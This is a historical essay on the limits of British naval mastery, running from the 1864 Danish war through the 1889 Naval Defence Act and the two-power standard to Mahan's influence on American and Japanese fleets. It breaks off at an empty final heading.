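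## The Danish war of 1864 and the dispute over how complete British mastery was

In the debates on the Declaration of Paris, ministers called blockade the weapon that best suited Britain. When Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark eight years later, many of the same men decided that the world's strongest navy could do little to stop them.

### Palmerston's warning

The King of Denmark also ruled Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies between Denmark proper and Hamburg. The duchies had about 950,000 inhabitants and the kingdom 1.6 million, according to 1864.dk's *A prelude to war*. Holstein was German and belonged to the German Confederation, a league of German states. Schleswig, to the north, had a mixed population and lay outside the Confederation. In 1852 the great powers had recognised one heir to all the king's lands, and Denmark had promised not to absorb Schleswig.

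On 23 July 1863 a member of Parliament asked Palmerston what Britain would do if the German Confederation sent troops into Holstein. According to Hansard, he answered that if anyone tried to overthrow Denmark's rights by force, "it would not be Denmark alone with which they would have to contend". He did not say who else would fight. He had just said that reasonable men in France and Russia also wanted Denmark to stay independent, and he expected no war. His answer as a whole was closer to a prediction than a promise. But Denmark, a small country in a border dispute, was bound to take it as a promise, and Palmerston had enough political experience to know that.

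In November Denmark adopted a constitution that tied Schleswig more closely to the kingdom. Confederation troops entered Holstein in December, and the Danes withdrew without fighting. On 1 February 1864 Prussian and Austrian troops crossed into Schleswig. Ten days later Denmark appealed for help, relying on Palmerston's speech and a treaty of 1720, as History Today's *Dreadnoughts Without Wheels* recounts.

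Palmerston was more willing to act than most of his colleagues. In letters to Russell that January and February, now held by the National Archives, he wanted the fleet brought home and said that "we are really not neutral in the war". Yet when Lord Granville, who led the ministers opposed to fighting, objected to a war for the treaty of 1852, Palmerston answered that there was no question of one. France and Russia both refused to help. Napoleon III was annoyed that Britain had not supported him over a revolt in Russian Poland and had then rejected his plan for a European congress.

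Britain called a conference in London, which met from 25 April to 25 June. Denmark agreed to give up Holstein and the south of Schleswig, but the two sides could not settle where the new border should run. On 27 June Palmerston and Russell told Parliament that Britain would stay neutral. By 1 August Denmark had given up both duchies.

### Why the Cabinet stayed out

Russell gave the Lords a fuller explanation, recorded in Hansard. He assumed that Britain was "predominant at sea" and that no Austrian or Prussian warship could risk leaving port. But he doubted that this would drive the German armies from Schleswig, Holstein and Jutland, the Danish mainland. He said nothing would do more to reduce British influence than for Britain to command the sea and Denmark to lose anyway. He preferred to keep a threat that other governments only half believed rather than use the fleet and let them see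 it fail.

The French government had told Russell that intervention would be easy for Britain, which had a navy, but dangerous for France, which would have to fight Germany on land. Russell agreed about the danger to France but did not think intervention would be easy for Britain. He worried about British merchant ships, India, and the trade with China, which already needed a considerable naval force. He also expected the United States to come out of its civil war with a great army and a formidable navy. He thought Britain could probably fight a war successfully with allies, but that if it fought alone it had to consider its interests in every part of the world.

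In the Commons, Palmerston said that the whole effort of dislodging the German troops would fall on Britain. His one reservation was that the government might reconsider if the enemy looked likely to storm Copenhagen or capture the king, and Hansard records laughter at this. Disraeli asked whether Denmark's independence now depended only on its islands, and called the reservation another of the "senseless and spiritless menaces" that had cost Britain its influence.

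Disraeli was right that the government had changed its position, since it had spent years insisting that the duchies mattered to the balance of power. But the navy could at least enforce Palmerston's new position, because Copenhagen is on the island of Zealand and an invading army could reach it only by water.

In July the Lords censured the government by nine votes, and the Commons rejected a similar motion by eighteen. Gladstone admitted during the debate that Russell had encouraged the Danes and threatened the Germans, according to The Spectator. He defended Russell by saying that he had stopped once he knew France would not help.

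### What ships could have done for Denmark

Denmark was already winning at sea. Its navy was stronger than Prussia's and blockaded German ports. On 9 May it fought an Austrian and Prussian squadron off Heligoland, in the North Sea, and Dawlish Chronicles' *War in the North Sea, 1864* calls the result a narrow tactical defeat for the Austrians. A truce began three days later, and the Danes resented losing weeks of summer naval operations to it. Denmark's success at sea had not helped its army. Prussian troops had stormed the army's main fortifications at Dybbøl, in eastern Schleswig, three weeks before the battle off Heligoland.

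A British fleet could have done the same on a larger scale, closing the straits into the Baltic and keeping squadrons off Hamburg, Bremen, Stettin and Danzig. German shipowners would have suffered badly, but merchants would have suffered less because they could send goods by rail to Dutch and Belgian ports, which a British fleet could not lawfully blockade. Russian trade had escaped through Prussia in the same way ten years earlier. A blockade also takes time to do damage, and Denmark lost the war in six months, including more than six weeks of truce. The attackers had also chosen a favourable season. In February, ice hampered ships in the Baltic, and the water and marshes that protected the first Danish defensive line had frozen.

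Denmark was hopelessly outnumbered on land. The Spectator put the invading force in early July at about 110,000 men, against some 40,000 Danes, half of them raw recruits. Britain had sent about 11,000 men to defend its own territory in Canada during the *Trent* affair, and a force of that size would not have closed the gap.

The islands are a harder case. On the night of 28 June Prussian troops began crossing to Als, off the coast of Schleswig, in small boats. The strait is only a few hundred metres wide in places, and Prussian rifled guns covered it so well that the Danish fleet could do little. British ironclads might have done better, but they would have had to fight batteries at close range in narrow water. Zealand, where the Danish capital stands, lies behind miles of open sea, and a British squadron could almost certainly have prevented a landing there, though Denmark would still have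 lost the duchies.

The navy may have had one small success without firing a shot. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament mentioned a report in July that Britain had warned the Austrians that its fleet would go with theirs if they sent it into the Baltic. The Austrian squadron did stay in the North Sea. If the warning was the reason, the British fleet deterred another fleet, a task one would expect it to do well.

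Russell feared for merchant shipping even though he thought the enemy's warships could not leave port. Raiders did not have to sail from enemy ports, and the *Alabama* had never needed to leave a Confederate one. On the day Palmerston gave his warning about Denmark, another member read the Commons a memorial from more than thirty Liverpool shipowners. They said that fast steamers bought and supplied in neutral countries were a weapon "against which no preponderance of naval strength can effectually guard". A year later Prussia was said to be expecting two large steamers from America.

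The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is a rough test of whether a strong navy could have stopped Prussia in 1864. France had the second strongest navy in the world when it went to war that July, and it sent squadrons to the North Sea and the Baltic. They disrupted German shipping but landed no army, and the Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan within seven weeks. Britain's fleet was stronger than France's, but it is hard to see how more ironclads in the Baltic would have changed the outcome at Sedan, or in Jutland in 1864.

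### Three meanings of mastery

A writer who calls Britain master of the seas may mean that it had the strongest fleet, that it controlled the seas, or that it could influence events on land, and the Danish war shows the difference between these claims.

Britain's fleet was stronger than the Prussian and Austrian fleets, and nobody in Parliament doubted it. Its lead over France was less secure then, because Britain had not yet overtaken France in ironclads. Controlling the seas required more than having the stronger fleet. Britain could have confined the enemy's warships to port and carried its own troops to Denmark, which is most of what Corbett meant by command, but it could not have guaranteed every Liverpool shipowner a safe voyage. Britain also failed to get the outcome it wanted on land, although it had said repeatedly that Denmark should keep the duchies.

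People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Ship counts that allow for readiness can settle whether Britain had the strongest fleet, but they are poor evidence of whether Britain could control where the border ran in Schleswig.

### The historians' dispute

Ross (2012), reviewing Rebecca Matzke's *Deterrence through Strength*, says critics of the Pax Britannica question whether the period was really peaceful and, if it was, whether British power was the reason. In another review of the book, Hudson Institute's *Pax Britannica*, a former naval analyst at that American think tank admits that he had based much of his thinking about modern deterrence on the idea of a Pax Britannica without realising that anyone seriously questioned it.

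Matzke defends the idea with crises that Britain won around 1840. StrategyPage's *Book Review* explains that she starts from the point that what did not happen matters more to a policy of deterrence than what did. In one crisis, France backed Mehmet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, who had taken Syria from the Ottoman sultan, while Britain wanted him out of Syria. In November 1840 a mostly British squadron bombarded Acre, on the Syrian coast, until its main magazine blew up. The Egyptian army withdrew, and France gave way rather than fight.

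This is good evidence that the fleet could decide a crisis, but the circumstances helped. Mehmet Ali's army depended on the coast, and Austria, Prussia and Russia were all on Britain's side. A French government thinking about war in 1840 had to worry about its Rhine frontier as well as its naval base at Toulon. In 1864 Britain had no such partners, and the army it wanted to force back was supported by railways.

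Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), makes the best-known case that the fleet's power was limited. He argues that Britain could afford naval mastery while it led in industry, trade and credit, and that it lost ground as other countries industrialised. He also stresses how little influence the navy had on the Continent, where Prussia beat Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871 and Britain stayed out each time. His evidence is mostly long-run figures for output, trade and spending, compared with the results of wars.

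These are separate arguments, and the Danish case supports only the second. Britain was near the height of its industrial lead in 1864, so economic decline cannot explain why it did nothing. More factories would have paid for more ships, but Russell already had as many ships as he could use.

In *British Naval Policy in the Gladstone-Disraeli Era, 1866-1880*, Beeler (1997) argues that the British fleet was adequate in these years because its rivals were weaker still. Older writers had called the period a dark age for the navy, with small budgets and a jumble of experimental ships. One of those ships, the turret ship *Captain*, capsized in 1870, drowning nearly 500 men. Beeler draws on budgets, Admiralty and Cabinet papers, and counts of British and rival ships. In his 1991 dissertation, *Steaming Erratically Towards the Dreadnought*, he had set out to judge the navy by the politics, money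 and foreign policy of its time as well as by its technology.

A fleet's purpose is to beat other fleets, so he is right to compare the navy with its rivals. The ironclad counts support him at the start of his period, when Britain was pulling ahead of France. After 1871 France had to pay Germany a huge indemnity and rebuild its army, which left less money for ships. Critics at the time tended to measure the navy against what it might have been. Later historians have revised the reputation of the 1880s in a similar way.

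The British fleet of the "dark age" was adequate against France but not useful everywhere. It did have a success in February 1878, when six ironclads went through the Dardanelles and anchored near Constantinople while a Russian army stood outside the city. The Russians did not enter. The ships were part of the reason but probably not most of it, since the army was also exhausted, far from home and afraid of Austria.

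Andrew Lambert credits the navy with much more. In *No More Napoleons* (2025), he argues that sound diplomacy and a strong fleet deterred any major power from attacking Britain for almost a century, according to History of War. In his view, the threat that mattered was a British attack on the coast, which could wreck the dockyards and arsenals an enemy would need, above all at Cherbourg, the French base facing England. His evidence includes ship design and the charts and intelligence from the Admiralty's hydrographers. The Naval Review agrees with him that Britain's coastal defence ships were misnamed, because they were ideal for attacking Cherbourg.

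The dispute depends heavily on how the Crimean War ended. By the spring of 1856 Britain had assembled a large force of gunboats and mortar vessels to attack Kronstadt, the island fortress in front of St Petersburg. Lambert thinks this force would have won the war, and that the Russians made peace because they knew it. The historian Howard Fuller objects that this leaves out the negotiations and the fall of Sevastopol. Austria had also threatened to join the war. Because Russia had so many reasons to make peace, and the attack on Kronstadt never happened, the war's end is weaker evidence of British mastery than Lambert needs.

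Fuller also finds little sign of a strategy of coastal assault in the warships that Britain launched after the Crimean War. Brassey's figures for 1893 fit this finding, since Britain had far fewer coast defence ships than cruisers. The figures come from late in the period, and ordinary battleships could also bombard a port, but we might expect a navy that planned above all to burn Cherbourg to have built more ships for the purpose.

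The Danish war counts against the idea that the fleet helped Britain keep order on the Continent. It does not refute Lambert's narrower claim about attacks on Britain, since neither Prussia nor Austria attacked Britain. His argument about the Continent is stronger for some places than others. The Past's *No More Napoleons* notes that his main focus is the Scheldt, the river that leads to Antwerp. A hostile power there would have had a base for invading England, and British ships could reach it. Schleswig was a less favourable place for Britain to intervene.

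Matzke, Beeler and Kennedy disagree less than their rival labels suggest, partly because they write about different decades and different naval tasks. None of them thinks that another navy could have replaced Britain's at sea in the 1860s or 1870s, or that ships alone could have driven a large army out of Jutland. They disagree about how much fear of the British navy shaped decisions in Paris, St Petersburg and Berlin. British Cabinet papers cannot settle that question, but French, Russian and Prussian papers might, where ministers recorded why they held back.

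Palmerston told the Commons in 1863 that "the dream of a German fleet" and the wish for Kiel, in Holstein, as a port lay behind the German claims. He added that Kiel would disappoint the Germans. Prussia moved its Baltic naval station there in 1865, and Kiel became one of the two main bases of the fleet that Tirpitz built.

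## The Naval Defence Act of 1889 and the two-power standard

The lean years that Beeler defends ended on 7 March 1889, when Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord of the Admiralty, asked the Commons for seventy new warships. He had read his predecessors' speeches to find out how large a fleet they thought Britain needed. According to Hansard, he concluded that the British fleet should at least equal the fleets of any two other countries.

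Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, had said much the same in 1817. Hamilton preferred to quote Hugh Childers, a Liberal known for cutting costs at the Admiralty, who was certain that he had left behind a fleet equal to any two others. Only one other European power had a considerable navy when Childers left office in 1871, but by 1889 four or five were spending heavily on theirs, so the same standard had become much more expensive to meet.

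Some people had compared Britain's navy with France's alone. A member of Parliament claimed in Hansard (1909) that until 1888 Britain had kept at least twice the strength of its chief rival. This was true of battleships in 1883, when Britain had 38 and France had 19, but not of ironclads in 1868, when Britain had 24 and France had 16.

### The manoeuvres and the scare of 1888

In the summer of 1888 the navy practised a blockade. Admiral Baird's fleet tried to confine Sir George Tryon's smaller fleet to Irish harbours, but on 3 August the fast ironclad *Warspite* and two cruisers slipped out of Berehaven, in the south-west. The Spectator described how the ships that stayed behind confused the blockaders. Baird's torpedo boats reported that several large ironclads had escaped, while the squadron watching the harbour said nothing had passed. Baird received the first report at 2.30 in the morning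 and took until 5.30 to decide what to believe, by which time the three ships had at least six hours' start.

Three admirals, Dowell, Vesey Hamilton and Richards, studied the results. According to Hansard (1904), they concluded that a fleet blockading fortified ports needed five battleships for every three in the ports and two fast cruisers for every enemy cruiser. Some of the blockader's ships would always be away taking on coal or under repair, whereas the enemy could choose a night when all its ships were ready. The admirals also wanted more and larger cruisers, according to a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *The Naval Manoeuvres*.

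The manoeuvres took place during a public scare about the navy. Lord Charles Beresford, a popular officer and member of Parliament, had resigned from the Board of Admiralty in January and was attacking its lack of war plans. O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, counts this as the second of three scares between 1884 and 1893 that each led to a large building programme. He thinks whether the alarm was justified matters less than how officers, journalists and politicians used it to get money for the fleet. In his account, naval officers devised the two-power standard without having seen a major war between modern fleets, and the public adopted it as a simple test despite its vagueness.

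### Seventy ships

Hamilton's programme cost £21.5 million. It consisted of eight first-class battleships of 14,000 tons, two second-class battleships of 9,000 tons, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats. Some accounts list 38 cruisers and four gunboats, but the Admiralty's statement in Hansard describes those four ships, of the Pandora class, as protected cruisers. These accounts also call the 18 torpedo gunboats torpedo boats, though they were 735-ton vessels meant to accompany the battle fleet.

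Private yards were to build 32 of the ships for £10 million and the royal dockyards the other 38 for £11.5 million. The ordinary yearly budget would pay for the dockyard ships. For the contract ships, according to an Admiralty memorandum in Hansard, Parliament would pay seven yearly instalments of about £1.43 million into a special account. The Treasury would advance money when the bills came in faster than the instalments. The Admiralty expected to spend £4.4 million on the contract ships in the second year.

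Hamilton wanted the plan in an Act of Parliament so that a later budget could not slow it down. If a contractor delivered late, the Admiralty normally had to return the unspent money and ask for it again the next year. The Act let the Admiralty keep the money and required the ships to be ready by April 1894. The dockyards had just finished the *Trafalgar* in three years and three months, for £100,000 less than the estimate, while a French battleship took nearly ten years. Britain could still begin building ships after a rival did and finish them sooner, as it had with the ironclads.

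The headline sum of £21.5 million made the programme look larger than it was, because many of the new ships would replace old ones. Hansard records Beresford's calculation that, after deducting guns and normal replacement, the real increase in shipbuilding over five years was £9.6 million. He had deducted the guns for the dockyard ships only, and deducting the rest leaves about £7.1 million. Beresford thought even the full £21.5 million was not half enough. He had drawn up his own programme for a war with France alone, on the principle that Britain should be able to sink every enemy ship.

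Randal Cremer, a Radical and trade unionist, opposed the spending and asked Beresford where the danger was. According to Hansard, Beresford replied that it lay in being unprepared, while another member said that the two-navy standard had shocked him and warned that a fleet worth £10 million more would cost more to maintain every year. Hamilton had told the Commons in March that he expected spending to fall as the programme neared completion. The historian Peter Keeling finds that most Liberals opposed the measure, though ineffectually, which corrects an older view that it passed smoothly. The Act became law on 31 May.

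### How worried was the Admiralty?

The American historian Arthur Marder gave the standard explanation of the Act in *British Naval Policy, 1880–1905* (1940). He argued that the navy had weakened since 1868 while the world became more dangerous, with war scares over Russia in 1885 and France in 1888. The manoeuvres then showed how difficult blockade was, officers and writers campaigned for a stronger fleet, and the prospect of a Franco-Russian alliance persuaded the government to act.

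Mullins and Beeler (2016) reject this explanation in *The Royal Navy and the 1889 Naval Defence Act*. They studied the reports of British naval attachés and how the Naval Intelligence Department used them. They conclude that the Admiralty was well informed about the French and Russian navies in the 1880s, and that neither its officers nor its politicians found them alarming, separately or together.

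The government's public statements fit this account. According to Hansard, Hamilton told Parliament in March 1888 that Britain had no reason to be dissatisfied with its ships, guns and men if it compared them with its neighbours' rather than with an ideal. A year later Sir Arthur Hood, the senior officer at the Admiralty, said the navy was better prepared for war than at any time in twenty years. Members quoted these remarks back at the government during the debates on the bill, and one complained that nobody had explained the "extraordinary change of opinion" (Hansard, *Naval Defence Bill*).

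But a minister has reason to sound confident when defending a small budget and worried when asking for a large one. Private intelligence reports are better evidence, and they give Mullins and Beeler the stronger case on what the Admiralty believed about the fleets of the day. The reports are less decisive about what it expected in the future. Hamilton told the Commons that the European fleets would add many battleships over the next five years, and a British battleship took three or four years to build, so he could have wanted more ships for 1894 without being alarmed about the fleet in 1889. According to Hansard, another member understood Hood to have said that the navy needed a large increase to regain its relative strength of 1874.

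The historian Roger Parkinson is also sceptical of the supposed weakness, but focuses more on what followed. In *The ‘New’ Navies as a Consequence of the Naval Defence Act* (2013), he describes a well-organised publicity campaign that taught Parliament and the press to judge the navy by its battleships, which created a demand for ever more of them. He thinks this habit also misled later historians about the late Victorian navy, which had many other ships.

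### Counting the fleets of 1893

By December 1893 the Liberals were in office and Hamilton was in opposition. He accepted that Britain's finished ships, including those of the 1889 programme, would equal the combined fleets of France and Russia the following spring. He then counted the large ships each country would be building or beginning in 1894. The figures in this table come from his speech in Hansard, with totals added for France and Russia.

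| Building or due to start, 1894 (tons) | Britain | France | Russia | France and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 3 (42,000) | 9 (106,000) | 8 (90,000) | 17 (196,000) |
| Coast defence ships | 0 | 2 (13,000) | 2 (8,000) | 4 (21,000) |
| First-class cruisers | 1 (14,000) | 5 (30,000) | 2 (23,000) | 7 (53,000) |
| Total | 4 (56,000) | 16 (149,000) | 12 (121,000) | 28 (270,000) |

The battleship row gives a deficit of 14 ships, but France had not yet started three of its nine battleships, and Russia had not started two of its eight. Without those five, the deficit is nine. Hamilton included French and Russian plans for 1894 but no British plans, because the Admiralty had not published any. But Britain had started two of its three battleships only in the previous fortnight, so its position was in one way worse than the table shows. Hamilton expected France and Russia to complete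 at least 13 ships by the end of 1896, before Britain could finish any that it had not yet ordered.

He counted 46 finished British battleships, some nearly thirty years old. Leaving out the oldest would have made Britain look weaker, but a fair count would have had to leave out old French and Russian ships too.

Whether Britain had enough battleships also depended on how large a lead it wanted. By Brassey's figures for 1893, France and Russia together had 27 first-class battleships built or under construction, and Britain had 35, eight more than it needed for equality. A 10 per cent margin, which later became the official definition, required 30. Blockading both fleets at the admirals' ratio of five to three would have taken 45, ten more than Britain had. A navy that met the two-power standard could therefore expect to fight its two rivals on even terms, but not to blockade them both.

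William Gladstone, now prime minister, had assured the Commons that nobody need feel the slightest apprehension about British supremacy. When Hamilton suggested that the assurance covered only the day Gladstone gave it, Gladstone interrupted: "Or the year." Both men could be right, since Gladstone was talking about finished ships and Hamilton about the fleet of 1896. Gladstone's own colleagues sided with Hamilton. Lord Spencer, the First Lord, proposed a new programme that would cost over £31 million, and Gladstone resigned in March 1894 after failing to stop it. Keeling traces Gladstone's defeat to his failure to lead the opposition in 1889.

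### Torpedo boats, the Russian alliance and Fashoda

French naval policy in the 1880s was poorly suited to a contest in battleships. A group of officers and writers called the Jeune École, or "young school", argued that France should stop trying to match Britain's battle fleet. They wanted large numbers of cheap torpedo boats to make it too dangerous for British battleships to wait outside French ports, a form of sea denial. Fast cruisers would slip out and attack merchant ships. The cruisers would not have to sink many, because the Jeune École expected rising insurance rates to deter British shipowners from sending their ships to sea.

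Admiral Théophile Aube, the leading figure of the Jeune École, became navy minister in 1886 and halted work on battleships. Hamilton admitted in 1889 that two years earlier he too had hoped never to lay down another battleship. But small torpedo boats struggled in rough seas, and new quick-firing guns could hit them as they approached. Aube left office in 1887, and France returned to battleships, though later ministers kept changing the policy. The Jeune École's analysis was more successful than its building plans. Torpedoes helped to make close blockade impractical, and Hamilton thought the fear of losses could disrupt trade more than the losses themselves.

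Hamilton hoped that the Act would discourage other powers from building. In June 1890 he reported, in Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, that since it passed Russia had begun two battleships, and France had begun four coast defence ironclads but no battleships. France had also abandoned a planned first-class ironclad, and Russia had abandoned two armoured cruisers. Any deterrent effect soon wore off, since by his own count the two countries had twelve battleships under way three and a half years later.

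British building under the Act may have encouraged France and Russia to build, but they also had other reasons. They became allies mainly out of fear of Germany, which had defeated France in 1871 and had let its own treaty with Russia lapse in 1890. France also had to consider the Italian fleet, and Russia the German fleet in the Baltic.

Paul Kennedy gives battleship totals for 1883 and 1897 in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery*:

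| Battleships | 1883 | 1897 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 38 | 62 |
| France | 19 | 36 |
| Russia | 3 | 18 |
| Germany | 11 | 12 |
| Italy | 7 | 12 |
| United States | 0 | 11 |
| Japan | 0 | 7 |

In 1883 Britain had 38 battleships and the other six countries had 40 between them. By 1897 Britain had 62 and the six had 96. Britain met the two-power standard in both years, since the next two navies together had 30 battleships in 1883 (France and Germany) and 54 in 1897 (France and Russia). But its lead over the next two had fallen from 27 per cent to 15 per cent, even after two of the largest peacetime building programmes in its history. The standard measured the danger of the next two navies combining well, but it did not account for how many other countries were acquiring fleets.

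Britain had prepared to fight France and Russia together, but the two did not join forces against it in the crisis of 1898. In July a French officer, Captain Marchand, reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, with about 150 men after a two-year journey across Africa. In September General Kitchener, who had just defeated the rulers of the Sudan at Omdurman, arrived with gunboats and a much larger force. Britain demanded that the French leave and prepared its fleet for war. Russia offered France little help, and the case of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer wrongly convicted of treason, had bitterly divided France. In early November the French government ordered Marchand to withdraw.

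Fashoda suited British power much better than Schleswig had in 1864. Britain already had an army there, and France could not send one without crossing a sea that the Royal Navy controlled. Britain's naval lead probably did more than Kitchener's gunboats to stop the quarrel from spreading, since France had 36 battleships to Britain's 62 and could have lost its overseas trade and colonies in a war. But the crisis did not test whether Britain could beat two powers at once. It also did not convince French leaders that competition was hopeless, and in 1900 their parliament approved a new programme with six battleships.

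### From two powers to one

In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, and in 1905 Japan destroyed most of the Russian battle fleet. France and Russia, the two naval powers behind the standard, were no longer likely to combine against Britain, yet the standard became more demanding. By 1904 Lord Selborne, the First Lord, was asking for a margin over the next two fleets rather than equality. A 1908 press cable, *The British Navy*, reports that his successor, Lord Cawdor, defined this margin as 10 per cent in large armoured ships.

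In November 1908 the Conservative Arthur Lee asked whether the government accepted this definition, and the Liberal prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said that it did (Hansard, 1908). Eleven days later Lee asked whether the two powers could be any two, wherever they were. Asquith thought so, "under existing conditions and under all foreseeable circumstances" (Hansard, 1908). He also said that the rule meant the same as his earlier promise to command the sea against any reasonably possible combination of powers. The two commitments would be the same only if the next two strongest naval powers were likely to fight Britain together.

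Winston Churchill, then a junior member of the cabinet, wrote publicly the next spring that the two-power standard had no meaning at present, because no such pair of powers was in sight. Asquith had to explain himself on 26 May 1909, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard*. He called the standard a rule of thumb and complained that people treated it like the law of gravity. He said it covered battleships, not the cruisers that protected trade, and that ministers should allow for distance and for the difficulty two foreign fleets would have in fighting together. Allowing for distance meant that ten Chinese dreadnoughts would not count the same as ten German ones, and it let him leave out the United States. Asquith insisted that he had withdrawn nothing, but these allowances made the standard easier to meet.

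On 18 March 1912 Churchill, by now First Lord, announced a different standard, under which Britain would build 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany. Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* records his reason, which was that the danger now came from a single well-trained navy close to Britain rather than from two similar navies that might cooperate badly. Suppose that Germany has ten dreadnoughts and the next European navy three. The old standard, a fleet 10 per cent larger than both combined, requires just over 14, and the new one requires 16. If the second navy also had ten, the old standard would require 22.

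Churchill added that ratios are misleading in war because losses are subtracted from each fleet. If fleets of 16 and ten ships each lose ten, the larger still has six and the smaller has none. He also warned that a 60 per cent margin was enough only because Britain had so many good older battleships, and that it would have to rise as they aged.

### A deterrent or a target

Because the standard was a ratio, Britain's target rose whenever its rivals built more ships, whereas they could have overtaken a fixed number. If Britain kept its word, France and Russia could not get ahead however many battleships they built. But they could force Britain to spend money, since one new French battleship obliged Britain to build one too, and under Churchill's rule ten German ships obliged it to build sixteen. The threat worked only if rivals believed that British taxpayers would keep paying.

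Publicising the standard probably mattered more in Britain than abroad. Foreign naval staffs could count British ships without reading Hamilton's speeches, whereas members of Parliament needed a rule simple enough to hold a minister to. Stating the standard publicly could still cause offence abroad. After Asquith's speech of 1909, a German newspaper called Britain's claim to supremacy an intolerable presumption, according to a cable in the Bush Advocate's *The Two Power Standard* (1909). Angry newspapers are weak evidence that the standard caused anyone to build a ship, though supporters of a German fleet could quote them.

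Hamilton had only announced what Britain would build and hoped that others would give up. Churchill tried to make the threat more precise by telling Germany that if it added two dreadnoughts to its published programme, Britain would add four. He also gave Germany a reason to stop by offering to cut Britain's programme by more than Germany cut its own.

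## Mahan's doctrine and British accommodation with the United States and Japan

Asquith could leave the United States out of the two-power standard in 1909 because Britain had already made concessions to it, as well as to Japan. In 1890 neither country had a modern battleship in service. Both built battle fleets over the next fifteen years, and advocates of these fleets relied heavily on a history of British sea power by the American naval captain Alfred Thayer Mahan.

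### From trade to battle fleets

Mahan taught at the Naval War College in Rhode Island, and *The Influence of Sea Power upon History, 1660–1783* (1890) grew out of his lectures. The American Historical Association's *The Influence of Sea Power on History* reprints the opening of his first chapter, where he starts from trade. Goods travel more cheaply by water than by land, so a country with a coast will trade overseas and want its own ships to carry the goods. Those ships need safe ports at both ends of the voyage and, on long routes, stations in between, such as the Cape of Good Hope. In wartime, the ships also need armed protection. Mahan concluded that countries have navies because they have merchant fleets, unless they have aggressive plans.

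Mahan admitted that by this reasoning the United States hardly needed a navy. The American merchant fleet had nearly disappeared from foreign routes, so he called the shrinking of the navy strictly logical. He thought a canal across Central America might change this, but he doubted that a "peaceful, gain-loving nation" would look far enough ahead.

Later in the book, Mahan turned from protecting trade to winning command of the sea. He thought that raiding enemy merchantmen with cruisers, as the Jeune École wanted, had never by itself beaten a great trading nation. He argued that a country had to destroy the enemy's battle fleet or shut it in port, which would leave its own trade fairly safe and the enemy's exposed. It should therefore build battleships and keep them together, since an enemy could defeat a divided fleet one half at a time.

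He also listed six conditions that help a country become strong at sea:

| Condition | How it worked in Mahan's history |
|---|---|
| Geographical position | England had no land frontier to defend and lay beside other countries' trade routes |
| Physical conformation | Good harbours helped, and so did poor soil, which sent people to sea |
| Extent of territory | A long coast was a weakness without enough people and ships to defend it, as the Confederacy found |
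| Number of population | The number who worked at sea or in related trades mattered more than the total |
| National character | A people that liked trade built ships and founded colonies |
| Character of government | England supported its navy fairly steadily, while Louis XIV of France spent his money on land wars |

Mahan thought natural conditions had mattered more than shrewd governments, though he allowed that individual decisions had sometimes made a great difference. Readers who wanted a fleet emphasized the decisions, because a government can build battleships but cannot change its country's geography. Britain's rivals could therefore use Mahan's book as a manual even though it credited much of Britain's success to geography.

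Corbett mainly corrected Mahan on the purpose of the fleet. As HistoryNet explains, he put control of sea routes ahead of destroying the enemy's main force, which annoyed the more traditional British admirals. He also thought it almost impossible for a navy to decide a war alone. Naval pressure exhausts an enemy slowly, and it irritates neutrals and one's own merchants enough to tempt a government to accept a weak peace. People live on land, so wars are usually settled by an army on enemy territory, or by fear of what the fleet will let that army do. The Danish war of 1864, in which Denmark won at sea but lost the duchies, fits Corbett better than Mahan.

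### Readers in Washington and Tokyo

Many critics have read Mahan's book as propaganda for an American audience, according to Classics of Strategy. The book was well timed, but it did not start the American battle fleet. The navy secretary, Benjamin Tracy, had already asked for twenty battleships in December 1889, and Congress approved the first three in June 1890, weeks after the book came out. Mahan had more influence later, through readers such as Theodore Roosevelt, who reviewed the book enthusiastically that year and pushed for more battleships as assistant secretary of the navy from 1897 and as president from 1901.

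American enthusiasts adopted Mahan's case for a battle fleet but left out his premise that a navy exists to protect merchant shipping. Around 1900, foreign ships, many of them British, still carried about nine-tenths of American overseas trade, so the new battleships had few American merchant ships to protect. The battleships did have new territory to protect, because in 1898 the United States took the Philippines and Guam from Spain and annexed Hawaii.

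A Japanese translation of Mahan's *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* appeared in 1896. Akiyama Saneyuki, a young naval officer, met Mahan while studying in the United States, watched the American blockade of Santiago in 1898, and helped plan Japan's victory over the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. His colleague Satō Tetsutarō argued in *On the History of Imperial Defence* (1908) that Japan was an island country like Britain and should put its navy ahead of its army. The army, which had its own plans in Korea and Manchuria, disagreed.

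Japan could not afford to match the American fleet, so Satō and Akiyama calculated how small its fleet could safely be. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50 per cent larger than the defender's. Seven Japanese battleships would be enough against ten American ones, since ten is only about 43 per cent more than seven. This strategy was closer to sea denial than to the command of the sea that Mahan had in mind.

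In Germany, Tirpitz used the same book to argue for a fleet in the North Sea. British readers loved it too, and in 1894 both Oxford and Cambridge gave Mahan honorary degrees.

### The fleets of 1890 and 1905

The 1890 figures below come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The figures for 1 January 1905 come from *The Naval Balance 1905* (Gogin 2015), a hobbyist's compilation.

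| Warships (thousands of tons) | 1890 | 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 679 | 1,695 |
| France | 319 | 635 |
| Russia | 180 | 513 |
| Germany | 190 | 462 |
| United States | 240 | 362 |
| Japan | 41 | 297 |
| Italy | 242 | 289 |
| Austria-Hungary | 66 | 127 |

The two counts may include different types of ship, so small changes between them mean little. The American total for 1890 is misleading because it includes many obsolete vessels. By the start of 1905 the United States had twelve first-class battleships in service and another twelve under construction. Japan's growth is too large to be explained by differences in counting. Britain had about seventeen times Japan's tonnage in 1890 and less than six times in 1905.

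During the Russo-Japanese War, the Fortnightly Review reported that Japan had begun the war with a fleet about a quarter the size of Italy's. By Gogin's figures, the two fleets were roughly equal. The magazine's count of six Japanese battleships and eight armoured cruisers is more useful. British yards had built all six battleships.

Britain's lead over France and Russia combined grew from about 36 per cent in 1890 to about 48 per cent in 1905. But Britain did not have enough ships to be stronger than every other navy in every ocean at once.

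### Venezuela and the canal

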